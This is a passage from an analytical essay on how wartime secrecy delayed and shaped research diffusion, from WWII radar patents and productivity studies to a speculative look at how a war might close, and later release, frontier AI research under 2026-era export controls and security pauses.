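The orders were meant to keep technology from the enemy. Gross tested whether they did by tracing new words from the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "penicillin", through the full text of open patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, use of these words followed much the same trend as use of new words from open patents. It then jumped and stayed higher until at least 1955. Gross concludes that the policy was fairly effective at keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

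The jump doesn't show how much of this the patent orders caused, because military classification covered many of the same subjects and also loosened in 1945, when the government published its radar pamphlet. American patents and books also don't show what an enemy learned through spying, or what it discovered in its own laboratories, as Stewart's committee had expected rivals to do.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

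The reviewers seem to have become less choosy during the war, since they imposed secrecy on about 25 percent of the applications they considered in 1941 and about 40 percent in 1945. If they had become choosier, the late secret patents would have been better inventions to begin with, and the comparison between early and late patents would not be valid. Gross also checked how often companies' later patents cited their own secret ones. Secrecy should not have affected these citations much, because a company always knew about its own inventions, and he found no clear change in them. That makes it harder to explain the main result by differences in quality.

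A more serious problem is that the Patent Office began printing citations only in February 1947, so the data miss any follow-on invention patented before then. Gross compares patents of the same class and year, which should lose similar numbers of citations. But de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) point out in *Do patents enable disclosure?* that he could not observe how knowledge spread while the orders were in force or just afterward.

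Patent examiners also chose nearly all the citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related. But the later inventor may never have heard of the earlier one.

The study cannot show whether technology as a whole advanced more slowly. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war. Patenting in them dipped from 1946 to 1948, but the end of the war effort could have caused that. Someone else may also have solved the same problem in another way, as happened with the matched filter, so a particular patent could lose its follow-on inventions with little loss to the public.

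### Secrecy orders since 1951

Some officials at the August 1945 meeting had worried that a permanent policy would drive invention underground and slow technical progress. Congress nevertheless adopted one with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act let inventors appeal and limited each order to a year, though an agency could renew it. By then, according to the online encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, the number of active orders had climbed back to nearly 2,400.

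New secrecy orders are now rare. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000 applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the recent rate at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications. The number in force is much higher because agencies keep renewing old orders. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792 in September 2018, and a speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent figure of 6,543.

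These later orders provide a separate test, with complete citation records and outside a world war. De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a secret invention, so they looked at the older, public patents it had built on. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, fewer new inventions should build on those older patents too. They compared 505 of them with 1,244 patents that had led to open inventions, matched by technology, age and the number of citations received before the secrecy began.

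Where an order lasted at least three years, the older patents received 1.35 fewer citations while it was in force, a reduction of 41 percent from an average of 3.31. A different statistical model gives 29 percent. Orders that lasted less than a year had no measurable effect. This supports the finding, because an ordinary application would have been unpublished for that long anyway.

Five years after release, the shortfall had grown to 2.48 citations, so inventors had not made up the lost work. In Gross's study, by contrast, the difference faded. One possible reason is that the 1945 release freed thousands of inventions at once, in fields where many engineers had just gained experience, while modern orders end one at a time with little notice.

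### Science cut off by the First World War

Most scientific results never appear in patents, which cover inventions. The closest measurement for science comes from the First World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied what happened after 1914, when scientists in Germany and its allies lost contact with those in Britain, France and later the United States.

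Most of this research was not secret, but it stopped reaching the other side promptly. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived at Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. Allied scientists then organized a boycott that kept Germans out of most international meetings in the early 1920s and formally ended in June 1926.

After 1914, the share of references to recent research from the other side fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share for research from home, or about 85 percent of the pre-war level. References to the other side's pre-war research did not fall in the same way. A political refusal to cite the enemy should have reduced both kinds of references, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work.

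Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists whose fields had depended on the best research from the other side, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other side also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. (One term introduced in these years, "magnetron", appears 9,638 times in later American patents.) The losses were largest among the most productive scientists.

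The 30 percent figure does not apply directly to radar. The biochemists stayed in their subject and lost access to the best work in it, while the radar physicists changed subjects and joined a network that shared its results. The figure is a better guide to how much secrecy harms people who keep working in a field without access to its secret research.

The recovery was also slow. During the boycott, the share of references to the other side's recent research, relative to research from home, was 25 points below its pre-war level. In the years after the boycott ended, it was still 19 points below. By 1927, the journals were arriving almost as quickly as before the war. German mathematicians, who had sent large delegations to every international congress before 1914, were absent in 1920 and 1924 and returned in 1928.

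## What war research added and what it displaced

A wartime result released years late could still have left the public ahead if peacetime research would have taken even longer to reach it. If Rabi was right that five years of radar research produced roughly twenty years of normal progress, much of the Rad Lab's work reached the public sooner than it would have in peacetime. MIT claimed slightly more in 1946, describing the laboratory's work as five years of "furious technology" that had advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years (quoted in Gross and Sampat 2020, *America, Jump-started*).

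Taken literally, Rabi's estimate means that by the end of 1945 microwave engineering was as advanced as peacetime work would have made it by 1960. Someone who learned it from a book in 1948 was still about twelve years ahead of where peacetime work would have been, so the delay in releasing the research reduced the gain only slightly.

But Rabi and MIT were judging their own work, and nobody can measure a normal year of progress directly. The estimate is easier to believe for techniques that took many people and a lot of money, such as making reliable crystals, than for ideas. Kolmogorov had published a theory of prediction before Wiener finished his secret report, and physicists would probably have found nuclear magnetic resonance within a few years anyway.

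### Where the speed came from

Much of the speed came from moving scientists into radar. Rabi estimated that the field advanced at four times its normal rate, but the Rad Lab alone had about 1,200 scientists and engineers at its peak. On average, they probably each added less to the field than a peacetime researcher would have, unless several hundred people had already been working on microwaves before the war. The move also took them away from research in their previous subjects.

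Vannevar Bush wrote that the war programme's advances were possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" from basic research before the war (quoted in The New Atlantis, 2020). Few people added to that backlog during the war. The economic historian Alexander Field likewise concludes in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that the war temporarily shut down basic research.

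War sped up radar more in some countries than in others. Germany had made great progress by 1939, but according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), too many competing agencies then ran research programmes that communicated poorly with one another. The study attributes much of the British and American success to central direction. It attributes America's slow start, when the United States was behind both Britain and Germany, to a lack of direction. Organization was not the only difference, because the Americans also received a magnetron from an ally. Still, the comparison suggests that a country can be at war and need radar badly without making the kind of progress Rabi described.

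### Places that did more war research

Economists can measure some of the long-run effects by comparing places that received more OSRD money with places that received less. Gross and Sampat did this for the whole country in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They collected records of more than 2,200 OSRD contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices, and of the inventions that resulted. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

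Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters. Each cluster is one type of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard are. They calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 OSRD had funded, and then followed the cluster's patenting from 1930 to 1970. Their main equation is

log(patents) = βₜ × log(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

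The cluster effect accounts for lasting differences in patenting between places, and the year effect accounts for national changes from year to year. The coefficient βₜ shows how strongly patenting in year t was related to the wartime OSRD share, compared with 1930.

Before 1940, clusters that would later receive a lot of OSRD money were growing no faster than those that would receive little. The heavily funded clusters surged during the war, fell back briefly and then pulled ahead for decades. Take two clusters of the same prewar size, one with 10 percent of its wartime patents funded by OSRD and the other with 5 percent. We would expect the first to file about 20 percent more patents a year than the second by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970.

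In Middlesex County, an extreme case, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell back to about their pre-war level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the growth might have had another cause. Gross and Sampat argue that the agency chose them to meet urgent military needs, not for their long-run commercial promise. Boston, for example, was not a centre of electronics. MIT got the Rad Lab partly because it had a few microwave specialists and was near an airport and the sea. The similar growth before 1940 supports this argument. But the whole effect came from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and such places might have benefited more from the postwar demand for electronics even without OSRD.

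The clusters also gained jobs. In 1980, manufacturing industries related to OSRD's research employed roughly 90 percent more people in counties that had done such research than in counties that had not. But the jobs data do not go back before the war, and some of the jobs may have moved from other places. Invention may have moved too, since patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding.

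Comparing the United States with other countries addresses part of this problem, because moving a laboratory from Ohio to Massachusetts does not change the American total. Gross and Sampat compared patents filed in the United States with those filed in Britain and France. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, American filings after the war were over 40 percent higher than expected from the trend abroad and from the technologies OSRD had not funded. General war damage in Europe should not distort the comparison much, since it would have affected both funded and unfunded technologies.

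Gross and Sampat compared American and foreign inventors who patented in the United States. The comparison shows that American invention shifted towards electronics and communications, but it is weaker evidence that total invention rose. In the technologies with the least OSRD funding, American patenting may even have fallen slightly relative to foreign patenting.

### How much of this was due to release

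OSRD brought several things to a place at once, including money, skilled people and new laboratories, and it also published the results. Gross could isolate the effect of delay in the secrecy orders because so many of the orders ended on one day, but no similar event separates the effect of OSRD's publications from that of its money.

Gross and Sampat checked whether the postwar growth consisted of direct follow-on invention and found that it did not. Almost all of it came from patents that did not cite an OSRD patent, and most of it came from companies that had not produced one. Patents by former staff of the Rad Lab and the Harvard countermeasures laboratory did not explain the growth either.

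Instead, new companies started up in these clusters, and existing ones entered from other places or technologies. Gross and Sampat think the war created a base of skilled people and companies that attracted more of both. Economists call this agglomeration. A company gains from being near others in its field because it can hire experienced staff, find suppliers and pick up ideas. By the late 1960s, patents in heavily funded clusters were also citing nearby patents more often.

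These results are evidence against the simple story that local firms built on secret inventions one by one after their release, but they show little about the value of the Series. An engineer who learned about microwave filters from one of its volumes had no reason to cite an OSRD patent. Publication also tended to narrow the gap between counties that Gross and Sampat were measuring, since a company in a county with no OSRD contracts could buy the same books as one next door to MIT. A comparison between counties would show less of the Series' effect as the knowledge spread more evenly.

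### The fall in manufacturing productivity

Field looked at manufacturing as a whole and found that it became less productive. His measure is total factor productivity, which is the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital (buildings and equipment). To calculate its growth, Field subtracts the growth of those inputs from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × labour growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

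Field compares 1941 with 1948 because he considers both to be peacetime years for the economy. By December 1941 the United States had done barely 5 percent of its defence spending for 1940 to 1945. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, Field (2018) estimated that manufacturing output grew by 1.98 percent a year over the period, labour by 1.94 percent and privately owned capital by 3.90 percent. This gives

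1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 3.90) ≈ −0.55 percent a year

He later added the factories and equipment that the government owned, which raised the growth of capital to 6.75 percent a year. With the same figures for output and labour, the result is

1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) ≈ −1.40 percent a year

At that rate, productivity in 1948 was about 9 percent lower than in 1941. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), his reply to a journal symposium on the book, Field reports that productivity had grown by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941.

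*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates a much steeper fall for the war years alone, at 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. Field trusts this figure less because nobody knows how to value weapons that only the government bought. For example, a B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, the price of bombers had not really changed, but if it was worth only two, prices had risen by half and the factories had produced less than the spending suggests.

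Even the figure for 1941 to 1948 is open to question. Field writes that much of the plant the government built was of little use after the war. Counting it as capital makes the postwar factories look inefficient, even if their engineers had lost no technical knowledge. Output per hour of work avoids this problem and still supports Field's argument. It grew by 3.22 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, then hardly changed between 1941 and 1948.

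### Learning that had no later use

Manufacturers learned a great deal during the war. Eighteen American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty cargo ships and needed fewer hours of labour for each one as they gained experience. Field argues that most of this learning was specific to a particular product, which the country then stopped making. Transport equipment other than cars, mainly aircraft and ships, rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944. By 1948 it had fallen to 2.7 percent.

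Meanwhile, companies had stopped learning about their usual products. American carmakers built no passenger cars between February 1942 and October 1945. Commercial television had debuted at the New York World's Fair in 1939, but the government banned television set production from April 1942 to August 1945. So the electronics industry lost more than three years of work on a major civilian product while it gained microwave radar.

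The government also cut back on roads, bridges, water systems and similar public works. Their stock grew by 4.17 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, but by only 0.15 percent a year from 1941 to 1948.

### Replies to Field

Robert Gordon made the best-known opposing argument in a 2016 history of American growth. He argued that the war taught manufacturers to produce more efficiently and that they kept the gains because, as Field quotes him, "People do not forget". He estimated that productivity in the whole economy grew about 3.4 percent a year in the 1940s, nearly twice the rate in the 1930s.

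Field objects to Gordon's starting point. In 1940 unemployment was still close to 15 percent, and productivity tends to be low when factories are short of orders, so any comparison that begins there will show rapid growth. Field instead finds that productivity grew at most 2.63 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, compared with 2.80 percent from 1929 to 1941. These rates are close, and they separate to 1.80 and 3.29 percent only after he adjusts for the unemployment that remained in 1941, using a rule he estimated from more than a century of data. His case against Gordon's figure is therefore strong, but his claim that the war slowed productivity growth across the whole economy depends heavily on the adjustment.

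His claim about manufacturing has withstood criticism better. In the symposium, Peter Meyer suggested that wartime factories may have done badly because they had to hire inexperienced workers. Field replies that much of the old workers' experience became less valuable anyway when factories changed products, and that employers prized women for assembling small electronic parts. Vincent Geloso offered Canadian data that support Field.

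Hugh Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts most of Field's argument but suggests that the war made engineers more confident and companies more willing to pay for research. His example is his father, a rubber chemist who advised the government during the war. His father successfully applied for 0.8 patents a year from 1934 to 1941, 0.5 a year from 1942 to 1945, and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff found no sign that the later patents used anything specific from the war, and he thinks the number rose mainly because his father's company grew. Field answers that the effect of confidence is hard to evaluate, and that too much confidence may have led the government into Vietnam.

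Vernon Ruttan made a different case for military spending, arguing that military research and purchasing had been a major source of commercial technology across many industries. Evidence about shipyards and bomber plants does not refute this, because Field's claim is mostly about mass-producing existing products, while Ruttan's covers new technologies such as computers.

### Where the findings conflict

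Radar does not fit Field's main pattern. Almost every important American warplane was designed before Pearl Harbor, and the factories' achievement was to build so many. In microwave radar, the Rad Lab and its partners started with a British magnetron but still had to develop most of the other parts and design complete sets. What they learned about sensitive receivers, pure germanium and the theory of feedback also had more uses after the war than the shipyards' experience of building 2,700 Liberty ships, since nobody needed that many again.

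Radar was also too small to have much effect on Field's averages. The services received about $3 billion worth of it, less than 2 percent of all wartime spending on munitions, while aircraft took $45 billion, about a quarter. So microwave engineering could have gained twenty years, as Rabi thought, even as productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell.

Field disagrees with Gross and Sampat more directly about what made the postwar boom possible. Gross and Sampat believe the war laid the groundwork for America's high-technology industries, while Field believes most of the economy's productive foundations were in place by 1941. They disagree partly because they chose different dates. Field's main comparison stops in 1948, before patenting in many of the OSRD clusters took off.

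Even over a longer period, though, the evidence does not support a general gain. Manufacturing productivity grew by 1.49 percent a year from 1949 to 1973, less than half its rate in the 1930s. Field thinks growth would have kept up its earlier pace without the war, but he cannot prove this, since it might have slowed for other reasons. The growth that Gross and Sampat found occurred in counties that were already leaders in the 1930s, which fits Field's view that the country was building on pre-war strengths.

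By the late 1940s, the public therefore probably knew more about microwave engineering than it would have without the war research, even though publication was delayed. But nobody has shown that war research produced a net gain for science and industry as a whole, and the evidence on basic research and factory productivity suggests a loss in the short run.

### Whether the gains needed more money

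After 1945 the armed services kept paying for research in many of the same places, so their money might explain the later growth. Gross and Sampat tested this by controlling for the government-funded share of each cluster's postwar patents. The effect of the wartime research stayed the same, and it was about as large in clusters with little government-funded invention as in those with a lot.

After the war, university science depended more on continued government funding. The Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of American university research from 1945 to 1970, and the most important one in engineering and the physical sciences. Political pressure then led to cuts of nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and this funding never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that after the cuts universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer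 PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

Some of those scientists became more likely to patent. Across the country, though, the cuts seem to have reduced invention that drew on science and narrowed America's lead in fields the military had supported. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then went into a long decline. One possible reason is that the scientists who moved to industry could use what they already knew for some years, but universities were producing less new knowledge and fewer people to replace them.

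The studies are compatible because they cover different periods and outcomes. Gross and Sampat followed patents up to 1970, before most of the cuts. A company in a cluster with few government contracts could also hire graduates whose training elsewhere the military had paid for. Local industry could therefore grow without much direct government money, even though the national supply of science and scientists depended on that money. Much of early postwar physics had also relied on military grants.

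## What AI research a war would close, and whether it would continue in secret

In 1940 physicists could still read one another's work on short radio waves in journals, although several governments were hiding their radar sets. AI research would already be partly secret when a war began. Companies do most of the research on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), and they withhold much of it for commercial or safety reasons. In 2026 the US government also began restricting some of it on security grounds. Progress could build up during a war and be released afterward only if the closed research continued and somebody kept a usable record of it.

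### What companies already withhold

AI companies used to publish much more. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and other companies built on it freely. Semafor reported in early 2024 that big technology companies had spent a decade recruiting academics by promising that they could keep publishing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and started a commercial race, the leading companies began asking employees to keep their results secret. In June 2026, The Information was still reporting that frontier companies were moving to publish less.

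*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from revised questions and the addition of new companies. But some companies clearly disclosed less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed how much computing it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

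Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing used for training, and how people use the finished models. They usually published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The missing information about data and computing matters most here, because another laboratory would need it to reproduce the research.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Publishing weights doesn't make a developer fully open. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of such models, averaged only 30 on the index. An outsider can use, test and modify their models without learning how to build the next one.

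Companies also keep whole models to themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, limited its Mythos 5 model to selected users for fear of cyberattacks and sold the public a restricted version called Fable 5, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described employees at both companies who thought their strongest models might never be safe to release.

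### The pause in code-breaking research

The US government has already closed one part of AI research without a war. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot yet work out the release lag as they can for Hey's detection of the sun.

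*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, and the administration asked the companies to pause. According to unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering having researchers get security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography and give the agency the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

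In 1940 the government made radar research secret and sped it up, whereas in this case it asked companies to stop the research. If nobody does the research, there will be no results to release later. The NSA may be continuing the work itself, though, since it has long had its own highly classified code-breaking tools.

Code-breaking is also an unusual case because, like radar jamming, it works best against an opponent who does not know about it. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make the decisions. A government at war would be more likely to want faster progress on AI that plans operations, controls drones or finds flaws in enemy software.

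The companies' statement repeats an argument that Stewart's committee made in 1945. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and said that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument, but both had very advanced models, and a less capable rival might take longer.

### What the law allows

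The government's most forceful step so far was an export control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

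The restriction did not last long. On 26 June the department let selected American organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Four days later it ended the whole directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The department's legal authority was uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that officials relied partly on a 2018 law covering emerging technologies. For the first time, they treated the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada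 sued.

Anthropic argued that the government had reacted to a narrow bypass of Fable's safeguards, which exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in that view. But whoever was right about the danger, one letter took two frontier models out of use within hours, and courts tend to defer more to the government in wartime.

Less formal controls may matter as much. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified NSA tests for frontier models and a government review period before release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press reports that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. But VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the arrangement to a secret system of regulation.

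The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, deals with supply, not secrecy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes its two main powers. The government can put its orders ahead of everyone else's, which it does regularly. It can also force companies to accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities, as it did with aluminium and copper in the 1950s. It has hardly used the allocation power since then, but in a war it might try to use it to take over data centres. When Rozenshtein wrote, the act was due to expire in September 2026, but Congress has renewed it many times and would presumably do so in a war.

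President Biden used a milder part of the act to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use its stronger powers on Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and declared the company a supply-chain risk instead. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a fairly good case for buying an existing model on new terms. Forcing a company to retrain one would be harder to justify, because the act does not clearly cover products a company doesn't make.

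Secrecy orders and classification, which closed most wartime radar research, would have less effect on AI. A secrecy order applies to a patent application, and an AI company can keep a training method as a trade secret without patenting it. (The Patent Office does not announce which inventions its orders cover, so some may already concern AI.) Under a 2009 executive order, classification applies to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The government can therefore classify AI research done under a military contract, but most frontier research is private. Congress could extend classification to private research by copying the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear data secret even when private researchers had discovered it.

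China would need fewer new laws. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilization lets the state requisition civilian property. DeepSeek and Alibaba could stop publishing model weights as soon as officials told them to, but they could not take back the weights already published, because people around the world have copies.

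### Proposals for a closed national project

Several Americans have proposed or predicted a government AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that officials would be seriously considering one by about 2026 or 2027.

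His forecast has come partly true. No one has announced such a project, but officials are more worried. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a federal AI task force, as reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The main argument for a closed project is the risk of theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, which outsiders can't check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a more cautious finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from a determined foreign state without government help. This is a good reason for the government to help guard the weights, but a weaker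 one for putting all the researchers into one secret organization.

Opponents object to the concentration of power. Another article in Lawfare argues that a secret, centralized project would weaken democracy and public trust. It compares AI to nuclear power, which lost public support partly because people associated it with weapons, even though it had killed very few Americans. The article also argues that a country gains more from leading in many uses of AI than from winning a race to a single goal.

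Some people favour public ownership for reasons other than war. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. Such laboratories might publish more than the companies do now.

The Rad Lab is a looser model for wartime AI research than the bomb project, since OSRD relied on contracts and shared the radar work widely with manufacturers. A government that needed AI quickly could work with AI companies in the same way, because they already have the chips and the staff. This seems more likely than moving everyone to a new Los Alamos, and it would probably leave more people who could explain the results after the war.

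### Chips, money and people

The Rad Lab grew from a few physicists to thousands of staff while working in secret. Frontier AI already has large companies, a lot of private money and many of the best people in the field, so a government would have less to add. A war could also take away things the research needs.

Chips are the most exposed to a war. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. The company has begun making some in Arizona, but not enough to replace the Taiwanese supply. A war over Taiwan could stop deliveries for years, though a war elsewhere might hardly affect them. China would lose less from a stoppage because its own factories make some of its AI chips, but it has fewer good chips to begin with.

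A government could make up for lost deliveries by taking chips away from ordinary customers. If a country has a stock of chips S and uses a share r of it for research, the computing power available for research is

r × S

Suppose that in peacetime r is one quarter and S doubles every year. A war then stops all new deliveries, so S stays the same, and the government raises r to three quarters. Compared with continued peace, researchers would have:

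| Time since deliveries stopped | Computing power for research, compared with peacetime |
|---|---|
| At once | 3 times as much |
| 1 year | 1.5 times as much |
| 2 years | 0.75 times as much |
| 3 years | 0.38 times as much |

The two cases are equal after about 19 months. The figures are invented, but other reasonable ones would show the same pattern, because a government can divert its chips only once, while the missing growth adds up each year. Closed research might therefore speed up in a short war but slow down in a long one. Attacks on data centres, which are large and hard to hide, would make the slowdown start sooner.

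Diverting chips would also cost the companies money. They fund research partly with what customers pay to use their models, and a government that took the chips or barred the customers would have to replace that income. The Rad Lab didn't have this problem because its only customers were the armed services.

American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, including China. The June directive cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's best models until the exemption two weeks later. A wartime government could make similar exceptions. The Rad Lab welcomed British and Commonwealth scientists, and the bomb project relied on refugees from Germany and Italy. But in a war with China, officials probably wouldn't clear many Chinese citizens, however useful they were.

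AI may make up for some of the lost staff. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios. If models take over more of the research, a closed programme will need fewer people, its secrets will be easier to keep, and it will depend even more on chips.

### Faster or slower

Closing the research could speed it up by making rivals share their results with one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their methods from one another, so they presumably repeat many of the same expensive experiments. An AI programme that pooled results, as the wartime work on crystal detectors did, could gain a good deal even without new staff or chips. This is a reasonable argument for a national project, as is the government's ability to give research priority over commercial products.

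The gain would depend on how strict the secrecy was. A programme designed mainly to stop spies would probably be run like the bomb project, which allowed much less contact between researchers than the Rad Lab did. It would then lose outside help without gaining much exchange among its own researchers.

AI developers learn a lot from outsiders who test and use their models. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, a British government institute and several private organizations spend thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards. Millions of customers then use such a model in ways its developers never thought of. A secret programme would have far fewer testers. The Rad Lab had the same problem and sent staff to the front to hear complaints, which worked because its users were all in the armed services.

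A closed programme with enough chips would probably advance faster in the few areas the military cared about most, but there is much less reason to expect this in other areas. OSRD mostly put off basic research, and an AI programme under similar pressure might neglect medicine, education and long-term work on safety. It would then have little secret progress in those areas to release after the war.

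### What would be recorded

An AI laboratory keeps far more detailed records than the Rad Lab could. Programmers save each version of their code, and computers log the settings and results of training runs. The weights preserve the finished model exactly. Bell's metallurgists had to give Bardeen and Brattain a piece of germanium that few others could have made, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

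The weights do not show how to make a better model, however. Nobody can tell from billions of numbers which data the developers chose, or which ideas they tried and dropped. The code and logs contain more of this information, but engineers write them for colleagues who already know the background. Developers may also have deleted some of the training data by the end of a war, because of copyright disputes or to save space.

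Outsiders would still need the research explained to them, and writing the Radiation Laboratory Series took a special budget and a large staff. AI companies have no obligation to produce anything similar. They may well keep good internal documents, but their low scores on the transparency index show that they now write little for outsiders.

AI could make writing a technical history much less work. A model with access to a project's code, logs and messages could draft one in days, and the researchers would only have to correct it. They would need to do that before they left for other jobs, as Stewart's committee advised in 1945. The model could not recover a reason that nobody had written down.

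Security rules might leave the record divided among teams. A spy who stole a radar report still needed engineers and a factory to build the radar, but a thief who copied a model's weights would need only the chips to run it. Managers would therefore have good reason to limit what each team could see. If each team knew only its own part, no one could write an account of the whole, and neither could an AI model allowed to read only one team's files.

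A government could avoid this by giving a few historians, or a well-guarded AI model, access to every team from the start. The Rad Lab did something similar with its historian, Henry Guerlac. Its staff also already talked to one another, so in the Series they could describe complete radar systems as well as the parts they had built themselves.

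## Whether secret AI results would be released and used after a war

A good record of secret AI research would benefit the public only if somebody released it while outsiders could still use it. In 1945 conditions favoured the release of radar research. The enemy had surrendered, the government controlled the results, most of the researchers were going back to universities, and other countries already knew part of the technology. Several of these conditions would probably be missing after a war that made AI research secret. A published AI model would also carry a risk that published radar research did not, because anyone who obtained the model could misuse it without building anything.

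### How the war ends

The Stewart committee's rule was that secrecy should last only while the enemy could use the information in the present war. This favoured a quick release in 1945, when the surrender was complete and the Cold War had hardly begun. A war between nuclear powers would be more likely to end in a ceasefire, with both governments still in place and building AI. Officials could then apply the same rule and keep nearly everything secret, because the fighting might start again.

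*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump directed agencies in June 2026 to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. A ceasefire would not remove the reasons for these measures, because the rivalry would also be older than the war.

Radar research was released even though radar still had military value, but some AI results would be more like jamming, which depends on the opponent's ignorance. A country that alone has a model for finding software flaws can break into an opponent's systems, but if both countries have the model, each can repair its own systems first. A government would have less reason to keep secret a better method of reading medical scans.

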